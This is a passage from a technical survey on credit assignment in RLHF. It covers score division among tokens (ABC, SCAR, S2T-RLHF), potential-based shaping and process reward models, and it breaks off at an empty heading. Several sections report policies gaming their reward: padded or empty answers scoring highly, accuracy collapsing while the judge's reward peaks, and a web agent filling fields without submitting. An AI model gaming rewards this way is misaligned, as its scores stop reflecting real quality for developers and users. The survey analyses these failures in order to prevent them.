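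Training can keep this ratio small. With the KL penalty that RLHF uses, the best policy never makes an output more than e^(V/β) times as probable as the reference model does, where V is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. With V = 1 and β = 0.2, the limit is 148, however long the output is. Developers who switch the penalty off lose this limit, but they usually collect new outputs from the current policy before each update or every few updates, so the data always come from a recent version of the policy. The policy may still never produce the better outputs that it needs to learn from.

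Two long drafts can make the same argument in different words, and Emadi's analysis treats such drafts as the same state. If a reward model does too, states recur, and total scores can reveal more about individual steps than a token-by-token analysis implies. How often this happens in a report of several thousand words is an empirical question that these theorems don't settle.

The quality of a long text is also not simply the sum of the quality of its parts. When two chapters contradict each other, the fault isn't in either chapter alone. A single wrong step can invalidate a proof, as in the lock example, but a report with one wrong date may still be useful. Ren and Xie prove that some rules between these extremes can be learned from a polynomial number of samples, but only if different step rewards lead to sufficiently different final scores. Their method also requires the rule to be known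 in advance, and nobody has a formula for how the sections of a report combine into its overall quality.

Human preferences add another difficulty, because when one output is much better than another, nearly everyone picks it, and the choices then show little about how much better it is. Jia and colleagues' error bound for preferences therefore contains the factor e^(2V), which they consider inherent in the Bradley-Terry formula. This factor is about 7 for V = 1 and 22,000 for V = 5. If longer outputs have a wider range of possible rewards, it can grow exponentially with length even when coverage is good. Ren and Xie's bound for preferences has the same main dependence on length as their bound for totals, but its additional constants also depend on the range of rewards.

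All the guarantees for sums assume that the scores are right on average or that preferences follow the true rewards. If a judge tends to miss false claims in the middle of a text, as GPT-4o did in long answers, collecting more scores only reinforces the learner's estimate that those claims do less harm than false claims elsewhere.

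## Dividing one score among tokens or sentences

Collecting more outputs takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to learn more from each score. One way is to divide the score of a whole output among its tokens or sentences. This produces a dense reward, meaning one spread over many points of the output, without judging each part separately. *ARCA* (2026) distinguishes such methods from those that train a model to score tokens.

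The simplest division gives every token an equal share, so each token in a 200-token answer with a score of 8 gets 0.04. Attention Based Credit, SCAR and S2T-RLHF are designed to give larger shares to the parts that mattered more.

### Attention weights

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced Attention Based Credit (ABC). A language model builds its internal state at each token by combining information from other tokens, and its attention weights set how much each of them contributes. ABC takes the weights that the reward model's last layer uses when it computes the score, rescales them to add up to 1 over the output, and multiplies each one by the score. If the score is 8 and a token has a weight of 0.05, that token gets a reward of 0.4. This adds almost no computation, because the reward model computes the weights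 anyway.

Chan and colleagues compared ABC with plain RLHF and with equal shares, using PPO each time. The table shows the average reward during training:

| Task | Policy | Plain RLHF | Equal shares | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Single-turn dialogue | OpenLLaMA (7 billion) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

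In dialogue, dividing the score equally achieved 86% of ABC's gain. An LLM judge preferred the ABC policy's dialogue answers to the plain RLHF policy's 69% of the time. On summaries, the difference between ABC and plain RLHF was within the margin of error.

Chan and colleagues also tested length by training GPT-2 to write reviews in four ranges, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. Plain RLHF failed more often as the reviews got longer, but the runs that succeeded did about as well as with short reviews. Training stayed stable at every length with all the dense rewards, including equal shares. Better credit assignment can't explain the stability of equal shares, because they carry no information about which words mattered. The researchers did little tuning, so other settings might have made plain RLHF stable. The longest reviews were also only about a paragraph long.

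### Shapley values

Attention weights are never negative, so ABC can't penalize a bad sentence in an answer with a positive score. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also gives an example in which ABC assigned a large share of the score to the final period and almost nothing to important earlier words. Its method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. Here the members are the tokens, phrases or sentences of the output.

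Imagine adding the parts one at a time and recording how much each raises the score when it arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here P is the set of all N parts, and v(S) is the reward model's score for a text that contains only the parts in S.

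Take a three-sentence answer to the question about the Moon's phases. Sentences A and B together give the correct explanation, and C blames the Earth's shadow. Suppose the reward model gives these scores:

| Sentences present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 2 |
| B | 3 |
| C | −1 |
| A and B | 6 |
| A and C | 1 |
| B and C | 2 |
| All three | 5 |

Adding C always lowers the score by 1, so its Shapley value is −1. Sentence A adds 2 points if it comes before B and 3 if it comes after, and each happens in half of the orders, so its value is 2.5. Sentence B adds 3 points if it comes before A and 4 if it comes after, so its value is 3.5. The three values add up to 5, the score of the whole answer.

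An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of parts. Three sentences have eight combinations, but 200 sentences have about 10⁶⁰. SCAR therefore groups the parts by grammatical structure and, when it examines one group, includes or leaves out each other group as a whole. The number of scores then grows with the square of the number of parts, so a 200-sentence report still needs tens of thousands of scores. On short summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours when SCAR divided the score among tokens and 7 when it divided the score among phrases.

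SCAR also has to score texts in which blanks replace the missing parts. Reward models learn from complete outputs, so their scores for these texts may be unreliable. Cao and colleagues note that filling the blanks with text from the policy and averaging the scores would be better, but would take more computation.

They tested SCAR with PPO on the same three kinds of task. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, who also worked on SCAR, gives the full results on test prompts after training:

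| Task | Policy | Longest output | Plain RLHF | Equal shares | ABC | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | GPT-2 small | 24 tokens | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | Pythia (1 billion) | 53 tokens | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue | OpenLLaMA (7 billion) | 256 tokens | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 |

In dialogue, the task with the longest outputs, equal shares and ABC finished below plain RLHF. The ABC experiments averaged the reward over all of training, which favors methods that learn quickly at first and may explain why their results seem to contradict this one. Dividing the score may speed up learning without leading to a better final policy. SCAR did lead to a better final policy, but its advantage was smaller in dialogue than on summaries. LLM judges preferred its summaries to those of plain RLHF 61.2% of the time and its dialogue answers 56.3% of the time.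 The tasks differ in more than length, so this is only weak evidence that the gain shrinks as outputs get longer.

### Sentences first, then tokens

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that dividing a score too finely does harm, because people judge sentences or claims and a reward model's score is too noisy to show what a single token contributed. Its method first divides the score among sentences.

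The method makes up to three variants of each sentence by deleting one word at a time, and the reward model scores the whole output again with each variant. The method uses the changes in score to estimate a direction for each sentence, which describes how changes to that sentence's internal representation affect the score. A formula from bargaining theory turns these directions into positive shares that add up to 1. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

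The shares can be misleading. If the directions are unrelated, the formula makes each share proportional to the strength of a sentence's effect, regardless of whether that effect is good or bad. If the three sentences about the Moon had equally strong effects, the false one would get a third of the positive reward. The small network has a similar problem because it trains on the same loss as the policy. With the loss as Chen and colleagues write it, the network can reduce its loss on a high-scoring output by giving more weight to tokens to which the policy already assigns high probability, whether or not they contributed to the score.

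During training, S2T-RLHF doesn't hand out separate rewards. It multiplies the advantage A of the whole output by a factor for each token:

$$A_t = A\left[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar{w}}\right)\right]$$

Here w_t is the token's share, w̄ is the average share, λ sets how much the shares matter, and clip limits extreme values. With λ = 0.5, a token with twice the average share gets 1.5 times the usual advantage, unless clip lowers it. Training still pushes the probabilities of all tokens in the same direction, so a false sentence in a good answer becomes more likely too.

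Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with a 2-billion-parameter reward model on preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4o-mini compared the resulting policy's answers with those of policies trained by other methods:

| Compared with | S2T-RLHF better | S2T-RLHF worse |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RLHF | 53.0% | 36.5% |
| ABC | 51.5% | 38.0% |
| SCAR | 48.1% | 43.1% |

When a 7-billion-parameter reward model made the comparisons instead, the lead over SCAR shrank to 45.8% against 44.1%. Finding the important sentences seems to have contributed little. A variant that gave every sentence an equal share of the score won 51.4% of comparisons with plain RLHF and lost 38.8%, while the full method won 53.3% and lost 38.3% in the same experiment. The full method also took 82% more time per training step than plain RLHF.

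The main argument for S2T-RLHF is that it makes training more stable. In one run at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the rewards of policies trained with ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of training, while those of the policy trained with S2T-RLHF did not. But the dialogue experiments in the ABC and SCAR papers used a slightly higher learning rate and their rewards didn't collapse this way. Dividing a score finely therefore doesn't always cause a collapse, and whether it does may depend on the models and other settings.

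The training settings for S2T-RLHF don't include a maximum output length. The longest limit in the ABC length test and the SCAR experiments is 256 tokens, and the average output in LongJudgeBench is about 36 times that long. So none of the three methods has been tested on a report of several thousand tokens.

### Why the best policy can stay the same

Extra rewards along the way can change what a policy learns. A bonus for every citation, for example, would encourage needless citations. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids this problem. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. When a new token changes the state from s to s′, add the reward

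$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. RLHF doesn't discount later rewards, so γ = 1. Over an output of T tokens, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In the sum, every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that only the first and last potentials remain in a finite episode. If every complete output has a potential of 0, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. All outputs for that prompt lose the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

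Suppose an answer has three sentences and a final score of 6. The potential is 5 for the prompt, 7 after the first sentence, 4 after the second and 0 at the end. The extra rewards are the changes in potential, which are +2, −3 and −4. Adding the final score to the last of these makes the rewards for the three sentences +2, −3 and +2. They total 1, which is the final score of 6 minus the prompt's potential of 5.

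PPO evaluates a choice by the rewards that follow it. For the second sentence, these are −3 and +2, which add up to −1, the final score of 6 minus the potential of 7 before that sentence. In general, the rewards from token t onward add up to the final score minus the potential of the text before t. The potential therefore acts as a baseline, which can reduce noise without changing the average update.

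The same applies to any division in which each token's share depends only on the text up to that token. The earlier shares are fixed when the policy chooses a token, so leaving them out only subtracts a baseline. RED, a method in Zhang's survey of credit assignment, appears to work this way, because it estimates each token's contribution from the reward model's internal state at that token. In most language models, that state depends only on the text up to that point.

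A good potential is close to the expected final score, which is what PPO's value function tries to predict. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trains a reward model so that its scores for partial texts predict the final score, then uses it as PPO's value function. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for algorithms that learn the value of each action, shaping leads to the same updates as starting with different value estimates.

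This kind of head start can save many samples, but it doesn't correct the final score. If the reward model gives a bad answer a 6 when it deserves a 2, the average update is the same whether or not the 6 is divided. Dividing the score also leaves any bonus for length unchanged.

### When a share depends on later text

ABC and SCAR calculate their shares from the complete output, so the share of the first sentence can depend on the last one. The proof for ABC uses a potential equal to the final score times the sum of the attention weights so far. The same opening therefore has different potentials depending on how the text continues, but the shaping theorem requires the potential to depend only on the state. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an earlier mistake about such conditions. Researchers published a method for converting any reward into a potential,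 and later work showed that it could change the best policy.

SCAR's proof avoids the problem because it assumes only that the shares add up to the final score for every output. Each policy then has the same average total as before, so the best policy is unchanged. This argument is correct, and it also covers the version of ABC used in its experiments, where the total stays equal to the score.

But PPO doesn't use the total for each choice. It ignores rewards that came before, which is only valid if the choice can't affect them. Suppose a policy has written an opening that would score 0.4 alone, and it is equally likely to continue with ending X or ending Y. Ending X builds on the opening and would score 0 without it. Ending Y repeats the main points and would score 0.8 alone. The Shapley values are:

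| Ending | Score of the whole text | Opening's share | Ending's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The text with ending X is better, but PPO compares 0.3 for X with 0.6 for Y and makes Y more probable. In its dialogue experiments, SCAR replaced only 80% of the final score with Shapley values and left the other 20% at the end. With this mixture, X gets 0.44 and Y gets 0.64, so PPO still favors Y. If PPO also counted the opening's share, it would make X more probable, but then the way the score is divided would not affect the comparison.

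Equal shares can also bias PPO's updates, because the size of each share depends on the final length. Suppose a policy has written 100 tokens and can finish at 110 or at 200, with a score of 8 either way. If it stops at 110, the remaining 10 tokens receive 0.73 in total. If it continues to 200, the remaining 100 receive 4. The update favors the longer text, although the reward model has no length bias. With negative scores, it would favor the shorter one. PPO often replaces distant rewards with the value function's prediction, but that function learns from the same distorted sums.

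Multiplying the advantage by a weight, as S2T-RLHF does, carries a different risk. Suppose a phrase has no effect on quality and appears equally often in outputs that score one point above average and one point below. If its weight happens to be 1.5 in the better outputs and 0.5 in the worse ones, the average update is +0.5, and the policy learns to use the phrase more. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), which trains on several rewards at once, also multiplies each advantage by a weight based on the token's relevance to that reward. The weights average 1 over a response, which keeps the total credit the same but doesn't rule out this bias.

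*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) addresses a similar problem with baselines that use later events. It avoids bias by removing any information about the agent's own actions from the baseline's inputs. This is hard for a language model, because everything after the prompt consists of its own actions. Another option is to reduce the extra reward to zero during training, as a method described in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) does. With ABC or SCAR, training would then end on the undivided score.

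It is unclear how much these biases matter in practice. SCAR reached higher test rewards than plain RLHF, so the biases can't have done much harm in its short outputs. They also disappear from Shapley values if the amount each part adds doesn't depend on the other parts, as with the false sentence about the Moon. Longer texts are less likely to meet this condition, because a later chapter often makes little sense without an earlier one.

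### Spreading information and adding it

Dividing a score equally among tokens or sentences adds no information to it. ABC and SCAR also extract some information about which parts of the output the score depends on. SCAR does this by computing many more scores with the reward model, which can help with credit assignment if those scores are accurate. When they are wrong, SCAR gives a more detailed picture of how the reward model scores the output, but doesn't show whether that scoring is correct.

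Suppose the only error in a 200-sentence report is that it gives the number of patients in a trial as 400 instead of 240. The reward model misses the error and gives the report an 8, the same score it would give with the correct number. If the score is divided equally, the tokens of the false figure get the same reward as any others. ABC may give them more, because numbers can receive more attention, but it can't make their reward negative. If the reward model also misses the error in every partial version of the report, SCAR gives the sentence the same Shapley value as it would with the correct number. S2T-RLHF's word deletions don't help either, because they measure how the score changes when a word is removed, and the score doesn't depend on whether the number is correct. If the report scores above average, training makes the false figure more probable.

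SCAR could do better if the reward model penalized the error in shorter excerpts but not in the full report. The sentence containing the error might then get a negative share. But the shares must still add up to 8, so the other sentences would get extra credit that offsets the penalty. The useful information would come from the additional scores for the excerpts.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that S2T-RLHF can't correct systematic errors in the reward model. Finding the false figure requires information that the score doesn't contain. T-REG, another method in Zhang's survey, gets some of that information from a language model. It has the model write correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, then gives more credit to the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two. A model that knows the trial had 240 patients might flag the false figure this way. Otherwise, a person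 or an automated checker has to compare the sentence with the trial's records.

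## Scoring the steps of a long chain of reasoning

A process reward model (PRM) gives every step of a solution its own score. Unlike methods that divide up one final score, it can add information that the final score lacks. Most research on PRMs concerns mathematics, where solutions come in steps and a program can check the final answer. A PRM is therefore worth using there only if it improves on that check.

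### Valid steps and useful steps

A step score can measure whether a step is valid, meaning that it follows from the problem and the steps before it, or whether it makes a correct final answer more likely. Suppose a coat costs $80, and a shop takes off 25% and then adds 10% tax. The final price is $66. The table shows steps that a policy might write, with invented chances of reaching that answer:

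| Step | Valid? | Chance of success before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "25% of 80 is 25, which leaves 55." | No | 90% | 5% |
| The next step: "10% of 55 is 5.50, which makes 60.50." | Yes | 5% | 1% |
| A different opening: "80 is 16 times 5." | Yes | 90% | 90% |
| Another: "We can add the tax first, because percentages add up." | No | 90% | 90% |

The last opening is invalid because it gives the wrong reason why the order doesn't matter (the actual reason is that both changes are multiplications), but the policy can still reach the right price from there. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also distinguishes validity from value, using a valid step that follows a fatal mistake. The step scores 1 for validity, while the partial solution has a value of 0.

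A model rewarded for every valid step can earn reward by stating irrelevant truths. If the reward depends only on the chance of success, the model isn't penalized for false reasoning that doesn't lower that chance. Validity and the chance of success diverge more often in long reasoning, because a model that checks its own work can make a mistake, notice it and still finish correctly.

Developers usually estimate a partial solution's chance of success by having a model continue it N times and counting how many continuations, K, reach the right answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns against treating K/N as the true chance, since N is small. With eight continuations and a true chance of 50%, the estimate has a standard deviation of 18 points. If the next step raises the chance to 60%, the measured change has a standard deviation of 25 points, so the real improvement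 of 10 points is hard to detect. One method in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) rewards a step for this change, measured with a second policy, and for the current policy's own chance of success.

*SCAN* (2025) points out that the estimate also depends on the model that writes the continuations. A strong model may recover from a wrong step, and a weak one may fail after a correct step, so sampled labels are an unreliable measure of whether a step is valid. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on sampled labels scored 28.9 out of 100, and one trained on human labels scored 56.5. Both started from the same model, but they also trained on different solutions.

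Sampling also takes a lot of compute for long outputs. Sampling eight continuations after each step of a 20,000-token solution with 50 steps produces 400 continuations. If they average about 10,000 tokens, they add up to about 4 million tokens, or 200 times the length of the solution.

### Choosing among finished solutions

The best-known evidence for PRMs comes from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People labeled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition-style mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covered steps that were technically valid but a poor idea. The researchers trained a PRM based on GPT-4 to predict these labels, using only those up to the first wrong step in each solution. They scored each solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that its steps were correct.

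"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution, by having it choose among finished solutions. Given up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM chose one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, it did so 72.9% of the time. On the same questions, a reward model trained on final answers reached 63.8%, and taking the most common answer reached 61.3%.

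The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by training three kinds of smaller reward model on identical solutions. The first learned from a check of the final answer, the second from the large PRM's label for each whole solution, and the third from its labels for each step. The second did better than the first, mainly because the large PRM could mark a solution as wrong when it reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and the third did better than both. Step labels therefore helped both by making the judgment of a solution more accurate and by showing where the error was.

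Lightman and colleagues kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and chose to leave training it on the step scores with reinforcement learning to later work. Their results therefore don't show how well the PRM would score solutions from a policy that can learn to exploit its errors. Lightman and colleagues also mention earlier work on school arithmetic, in which supervising steps and supervising outcomes led to similar final performance.

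### Fifty labels at 95% accuracy

Suppose a process reward model (PRM) labels each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. It would then label every step of a 50-step solution correctly only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). To do so half the time, it would need to be 98.6% accurate on each step.

A single wrong label can prevent a process reward model (PRM) from locating the first error in a solution. If the PRM labels each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it has a 21% chance of locating a first error in step 30, because it must label all 30 steps correctly. Scoring a solution by multiplying its step scores has a related weakness. If a PRM gives every valid step a probability of 0.95, a flawless solution scores 0.60 with 10 steps and 0.08 with 50, so this method favors short solutions. The effect was small for the solutions that Lightman and colleagues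 labeled, which had only about 11 labeled steps each.

Labeling errors mostly average out when each label affects only its own step and the policy trains on many outputs. A valid step earns a reward of 1 in 95% of cases and an invalid step does in 5%, so their average rewards differ by 0.90 instead of 1. The wrong labels also add some noise, but the average update still favors valid steps.

Real errors are rarely independent from step to step. A process reward model (PRM) that is 95% accurate per step could label every step correctly in nine solutions out of ten and guess on the tenth. For reinforcement learning, a PRM that always overrates the same kind of step is more dangerous, because the policy can learn to write that kind of step more often.

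### DeepSeek's decision

DeepSeek trained its best-known model, R1, on reasoning tasks without a learned reward model for either steps or outcomes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives two reasons. The researchers had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale training, and retraining the reward models in response would take more computation and complicate the process.

They also objected to PRMs specifically, because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and intermediate steps are hard to check. Models may not label steps well enough, and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. The researchers thought PRMs were good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but in their experiments the benefit for training was small relative to the added computation. They published no figures for these attempts, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

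Checking only the final answer can still produce large gains in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained without example solutions, was rewarded only for correct answers and proper formatting. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, with outputs of up to 32,768 tokens for most of training and 65,536 after that. For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers also used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 updates, because longer training risked teaching the model to exploit them.

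A final-answer check penalizes every part of a failed solution equally, including the correct steps. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) examined 3,000 failed solutions and found at least one correct step in 88% of them. On average, the part before the first error made up 34% of the solution. A final-answer check can also reward poor reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that training with this check teaches models to guess an answer and verify it instead of deriving it, since both earn the same reward, but the paper does not test this explanation.

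### Comparing rewards in small models

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared the two kinds of reward directly. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on school arithmetic, using GRPO. One reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in a reference solution, less a penalty for writing far too many steps. The other was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Three further runs mixed the two:

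| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

The step reward added 10 points over the final-answer check. GRPO received only the average of the step scores, one number for the whole solution, so the reward didn't identify which steps were wrong. It helped because it was a finer score, which could distinguish a nearly correct solution from a hopeless one. It also relied on reference solutions, which contain far more information than a final answer and don't exist for most long tasks.

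The reasoning seems to have become worse after training on steps. On 45 questions, it was valid in 56% of solutions before any training, 40% after training on final answers and 22% after training on steps. Palandye and colleagues write that the step reward made reasoning more valid, but these are their own measurements and they contradict that claim. Training on steps also produced the longest solutions relative to the references. Giving the final answer a weight of 0.1 in the reward raised validity to 60% and lowered accuracy by less than 3 points.

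Palandye and colleagues ran each condition once and warn that the differences are only indicative. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) shows how misleading a single run can be. In small models that answer questions about videos, accuracy was 0.867 with rewards for the reasoning steps and 0.870 without them. The rewards seemed to raise the score for locating objects precisely in the video by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, but repeating the training without them from a different random start changed the same score by 0.015. Giving tokens strong credit for their own steps lowered accuracy to 0.842.

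### Step scores when every answer fails

On hard problems, every answer in a group may fail, and a model trained with GRPO then learns nothing from that group. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got no reward on 46% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and still got none on 40% after a full pass through the training data.

Their method uses step scores only for such groups. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training is ordinary GRPO. If all the answers are wrong, a PRM scores the steps, and every token in step j of answer i gets credit for that step and all later ones:

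$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

Here r is the PRM's score for a step and S_i is the number of steps. The method then normalizes the credits within the group, as GRPO does with scores. For example, if a wrong answer has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, its steps get credits of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 before normalization.

Agrawal and colleagues report average gains of about 20% for the small model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. These are averages of relative changes, so a large relative gain on one difficult test counts heavily. The average accuracies on their six mathematics tests, which we calculated from their results, show smaller gains:

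| Training reward | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check (GRPO) | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Final-answer check (Dr. GRPO, a variant) | 26.6% | – |
| Product of the step scores, always | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Product of the step scores, only if all answers fail | 26.7% | – |
| Separate step credits, always | 21.7% | – |
| Separate step credits, only if all answers fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% | 43.6% |

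VeriGate added 3.0 points over GRPO for the small model and 1.6 for the large one. Most of the small model's gain came from one test, and the large model's gain on the 2024 AIME was one problem out of 30. The small model's gain over Dr. GRPO was only 1.2 points. Restricting step scores to failed groups mattered much more than keeping a separate score for each step. With this restriction, multiplying the step scores into a single score for the whole answer still reached 26.7%, so keeping them separate added about a point.

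In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues trained the small model only on MATH problems it had failed completely. Average accuracy on the six tests was 14.9% with the final-answer check, 23.4% with the product of step scores and 24.7% with VeriGate. Step scores help most where the final-answer check almost never gives a reward, though here too, most of the gain came from using their product, which doesn't credit each step separately.

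The researchers prove that VeriGate ignores any change that raises all the credits in a group by the same amount. However, raising every step's score equally can still favor longer answers. If a policy finds a phrase that adds 0.1 to each step's score, the first step of a ten-step answer gains 1.0 in credit, because its credit includes ten scores, while the first step of a four-step answer gains 0.4. Even without such a phrase, ten mediocre steps scoring 0.5 each give the first step more credit than four good steps scoring 0.9 each.

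The small model could write at most 512 tokens per answer, and the large model 2,048. Palandye and colleagues allowed 1,024. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about training on reasoning as long as DeepSeek's.

### A judge that learns from outcomes

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) reduce the cost of step labels with a method called TIPS. A language model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is right. It gets a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of how it labeled the steps. A model that finds the wrong step should be more likely to predict the outcome correctly, so training should reinforce careful checking.

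With 3,200 solutions, this raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2, compared with 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini. The judge's accuracy on two sets of competition problems rose by less than two points, so the gain didn't come simply from getting better at mathematics. The written reasoning was essential, since a related model's score rose by 13.9 points with reasoning but by only 0.7 when it had to give its labels without reasoning first.

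Fan and colleagues also offer an explanation from information theory:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \geq H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information about the true step labels Y that the judge's written reasoning Z adds to what its internal state R already contains. The first term on the right is how uncertain the outcome D is before the judge reasons. The second depends on the judge's error rate P_e, and the third is how uncertain the outcome remains once the step labels are known. If these three terms are 1, 0.47 (for an error rate of 10%) and 0.1 bits, the reasoning must add at least 0.43 bits of information about the step labels.

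This bound cannot exceed 1 bit, because the outcome is either right or wrong. Identifying the first wrong step among 50, or establishing that there is none, can take 5.7 bits. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge can locate errors, so support for TIPS has to come from the experiments. Human experts checked 60 solutions and found that one TIPS judge had identified the first error in 47 and had also explained it correctly in 38 of those.

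Better step labels barely helped with choosing answers. Given eight solutions per problem, the untrained judge picked a correct one 72.8% of the time and the trained judge 73.3%. Taking the most common answer was correct 67.8% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 78.1%. A judge can often reject a wrong solution without knowing exactly where it fails, for instance by solving the problem itself. Fan and colleagues didn't train a policy on the labels, so it is unknown whether the labels would add anything to a final-answer check in training.

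The method also depends on a close connection between steps and outcomes. On tasks for agents, accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, in which case there may be no wrong step to find. Another model Fan and colleagues tried got better at predicting outcomes, but its step labels improved at first and then got worse. It had apparently learned a shortcut for recognizing wrong solutions.

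### How policies exploit step scorers

Agrawal and colleagues trained a policy on the product of the step scores from a process reward model (PRM). The PRM gave the policy's answers an average score of 0.51, although only 1.7% of them were right. VeriGate's answers were right about as often but scored 0.20. A second PRM, not used in training, scored VeriGate's answers higher than the first policy's, at 0.14 compared with 0.03. Wrong answers with high scores tended to be longer and have more steps.

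Exploiting the reward can also make answers shorter. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained on a conventional PRM came to write empty or nonsensical answers that still scored highly. Another policy, trained on a PRM that had learned without step labels, took longer to fail but eventually wrote only a single step. Some of these incentives come from how the algorithm combines step scores. Adding positive scores rewards extra steps, while multiplying scores penalizes them.

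*Stop Summation* (2025) recommends using the lowest step score instead of the sum. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a higher sum than 0.8 and 0.8 but a much lower minimum, which fits the idea that one bad step can ruin a solution. Using the minimum still leaves open what counts as a step. In one run from *Logs of PURE*, the training records for this method, the baseline favored answers with fewer steps, and the policy put everything into one very long step. Checking final answers can also help stabilize training. In the same records, training on summed scores became stable too when the researchers had reference answers for all 8,000 problems instead of 800.

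A policy can exploit a judge even when the judge has the correct solution. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare a policy's reasoning with a reference solution and give the reasoning a single score of 0, 0.5 or 1, rather than a score for each step. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, first rose to 44.0%. Answers then became much longer, and accuracy fell to 2.4% while the reward reached its maximum of 1.0.

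Tan and colleagues avoided the collapse by using the judge only to compare answers that had passed the final-answer check. Suppose two of four answers are right, and the judge gives one of these a 1 and the other a 0.5. The check gives the right answers an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The judge then adds 1 to the better of the right answers and subtracts 1 from the other, for totals of 2, 0, −1 and −1. This method reached 51.3% accuracy, compared with 46.3% for the check alone and 46.7% for multiplying the judge's score by the result of the check. In the example, multiplying would give advantages of about 1.5, 0.3, −0.9 and −0.9, with a smaller gap between the two right answers.

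This approach improves reasoning that already succeeds, but it provides no signal when every answer fails, which is the case VeriGate addresses. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training agents, describes the same problem on websites. An agent that received a reward for each step kept filling in form fields and never submitted the form. Rewarding steps only after a successful submission stopped this, but an untrained agent never succeeded, so it received no reward. The guide recommends rewarding progress even in failed attempts, as long as a program verifies the progress from the website's state rather than the agent's actions.

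## Scoring the sections and criteria of a long text

Reports, stories and essays have no final answer to check, so their reward has to come from a judgment of quality. Suppose a report has five sections and should be accurate, clear, complete and well organized. A judge can score each section (five scores), score the whole report on each criterion (four), or score each section on each criterion (20). The training algorithm can use section scores to locate the weak parts of a report. Scoring by criterion gives the judge more specific questions, but if the algorithm averages the criterion scores into one number for the whole report, every token still gets the same advantage.

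### One reward for the whole text

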